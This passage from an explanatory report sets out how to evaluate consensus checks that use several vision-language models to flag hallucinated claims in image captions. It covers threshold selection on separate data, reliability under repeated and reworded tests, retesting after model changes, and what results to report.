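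The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of labels and measure the rates once on another. All claims about the same photograph should go into the same set. Otherwise, the settings may suit particular photographs that also appear in the test. Choosing settings on a small set is also risky. SKstars' combined system did much worse on the test than either of its models had done on 50 development answers.

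### Comparison with the best single verifier

A consensus check that makes five calls per claim should outperform the best single-verifier check available for the same price, which might be asking the best verifier five times or a larger model once. The best verifier should be chosen using the development labels, since choosing it after the test would give it an unfair advantage.

Only claims on which the committee and the single verifier disagree help show which is more accurate. In the remote-sensing study, the other two judges outvoted GPT-5.2 on about 5% of answers, so a random sample of 100 answers would contain only about five disagreements. Labelling 100 answers on which GPT-5.2 was outvoted would show much more clearly whether the other two judges were right more often than wrong when they overruled it.

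### Repeating and rewording the test

A check should give much the same flags when nothing important has changed. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, borrowed methods from psychological testing to assess hallucination benchmarks. Their framework, called HQM, has four measures:

- Test-retest reliability is the correlation between models' scores when the same test is run twice with different random seeds.
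- Parallel-forms reliability is the correlation between their scores on the original test and on a reworded version.
- Content validity is the share of test items with a correct label and the intended type of hallucination.
- Criterion validity is the correlation between the automatic scores and human evaluation.

The framework was applied to six benchmarks, using 20 versions of nine older VLMs. POPE had a nearly perfect test-retest reliability of 0.9996, but its parallel-forms reliability was only 0.36. The parallel form negated each question, which reversed the correct answer. Qwen-VL-7B answered "yes" to 32.5% of the original questions and just 2.1% of the negated ones, and its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%. A result can therefore be highly repeatable and still depend on the wording.

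The POPE benchmark had a content validity of 0.84, so 16% of the sampled items had a wrong label or some other fault. Anyone who tests a check on an existing benchmark should inspect some of the labels first, because a correct flag may count as a false alarm if the label is wrong.

It makes sense to compare repeated runs of a consensus check claim by claim, because two runs can each flag 10% of claims without flagging any of the same ones. Running the check twice with the same prompts and once with reworded ones would separate random variation from sensitivity to wording.

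### Retesting after a change

When a verifier changes, the old labelled claims are still useful because the photographs and the correct labels are the same. Running the new version on them shows which flags have changed. The new version may also need a new threshold, even if it is more accurate, because it may flag more or fewer claims than before.

When the captioning model changes, people have to label a new sample of claims, because the new model's errors may be harder to detect, as they were for Gemini 3 Pro's captions in HalDec-Bench. They also need new labels if the images change, for example from daytime to night-time photographs.

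Replacing a verifier and the captioning model at the same time makes the results hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues tested RADAR, a method that has a VLM zoom in on the relevant part of an image before answering. In one version of the test, RADAR lowered the share of answers flagged by GPT-5.2 from 49.6% to 38.8%, and the share flagged by Gemini 3 Pro from 68.2% to 65.8%. Someone who switched from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Pro while introducing RADAR would have seen the rate rise from 49.6% to 65.8%, even though both judges flagged fewer answers with RADAR.

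### What to report

A report of a consensus check should state:

- where the images came from, which model wrote the answers and when the test took place;
- the verifiers' exact versions, prompts and settings, and which of them share a developer or components;
- how the check divided answers into claims, and how it counted dependent claims, abstentions and ties;
- the vote threshold and the separate data used to choose it;
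- how many claims people labelled at each vote count, what evidence they saw and how often they agreed with one another;
- the detection rate, false alarm rate and precision for each type of hallucination, with the underlying counts, 95% intervals and the share of claims that were hallucinated;
- the number of hallucinations found among unanimously passed claims, and the number of those claims that people labelled;
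- the committee's own agreement with people, next to that of its best single verifier at the same cost;
- the share of flags that changed when the test was repeated and when the prompts were reworded.
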